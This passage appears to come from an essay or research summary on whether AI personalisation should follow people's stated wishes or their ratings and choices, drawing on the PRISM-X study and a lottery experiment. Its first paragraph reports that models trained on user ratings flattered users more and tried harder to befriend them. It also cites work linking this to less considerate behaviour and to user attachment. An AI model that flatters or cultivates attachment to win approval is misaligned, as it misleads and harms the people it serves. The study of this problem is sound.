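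The argument against relying on choices is that people may choose things they would not want on reflection. In PRISM-X, a language model scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for flattery and undue agreement. Each extra point was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, even among replies of equal length. The corresponding increases were 1.1 points for attempts to act like the user's friend and 4.9 for specific, useful content, so people did not reward only bad habits. But the models that Kirk and colleagues trained on people's ratings flattered users more and tried harder to befriend them than the generic model did, as well as giving more specific replies. The researchers cite other work in which flattering AI made people behave less considerately and friendly AI led some users to become attached to it. Ratings given a few minutes into a conversation cannot capture these effects.

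Prediction tests cannot settle the dispute, because they treat the choice as the right answer. If someone writes "tell me when I'm wrong" and then gives high ratings to replies that agree with them, each of those ratings lowers the statement's score. The score would be the same whether the person had misdescribed their wishes or had given in to a temptation they were trying to resist. In the second case, the statement is like asking a friend not to offer them cigarettes, and following their choices would defeat its purpose.

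It is also unclear which behaviour should count as a person's choice. PRISM-X recorded ratings, rankings, the price people said they would pay for each model, which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote to it. Ratings and prices identified the same favourite model 72% of the time. The model people said they preferred matched the one they talked to only about 30% to 39% of the time. A company that trains on how long people chat may therefore learn something quite different from one that trains on ratings, although both could claim to follow revealed preference.

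PRISM-X participants found personalisation based on written instructions about as acceptable as personalisation based on their ratings, with average scores of 76 and 73 on a 100-point scale.

Some statements and choices only seem to conflict. Suppose a person asks for short answers but keeps picking the longer one. The developer could show them two replies with the same content, one of them padded. If they pick the shorter reply, they probably meant "no padding", and both their statement and their earlier choices were right. If they pick the padded one, the developer could point out the conflict and ask which to follow. A fairer test for flattery would take longer. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that follows their words or one that follows their ratings, have them use it for a month, and then ask which they want to keep. People would still be making a choice, but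 they would know what each assistant was like to use over time.

If developers give a model both a person's instructions and their past choices without saying which takes priority, they leave that decision to the model. In the lottery experiment, the instructions and past choices led to different predictions on about a quarter of the questions. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but did not test this.
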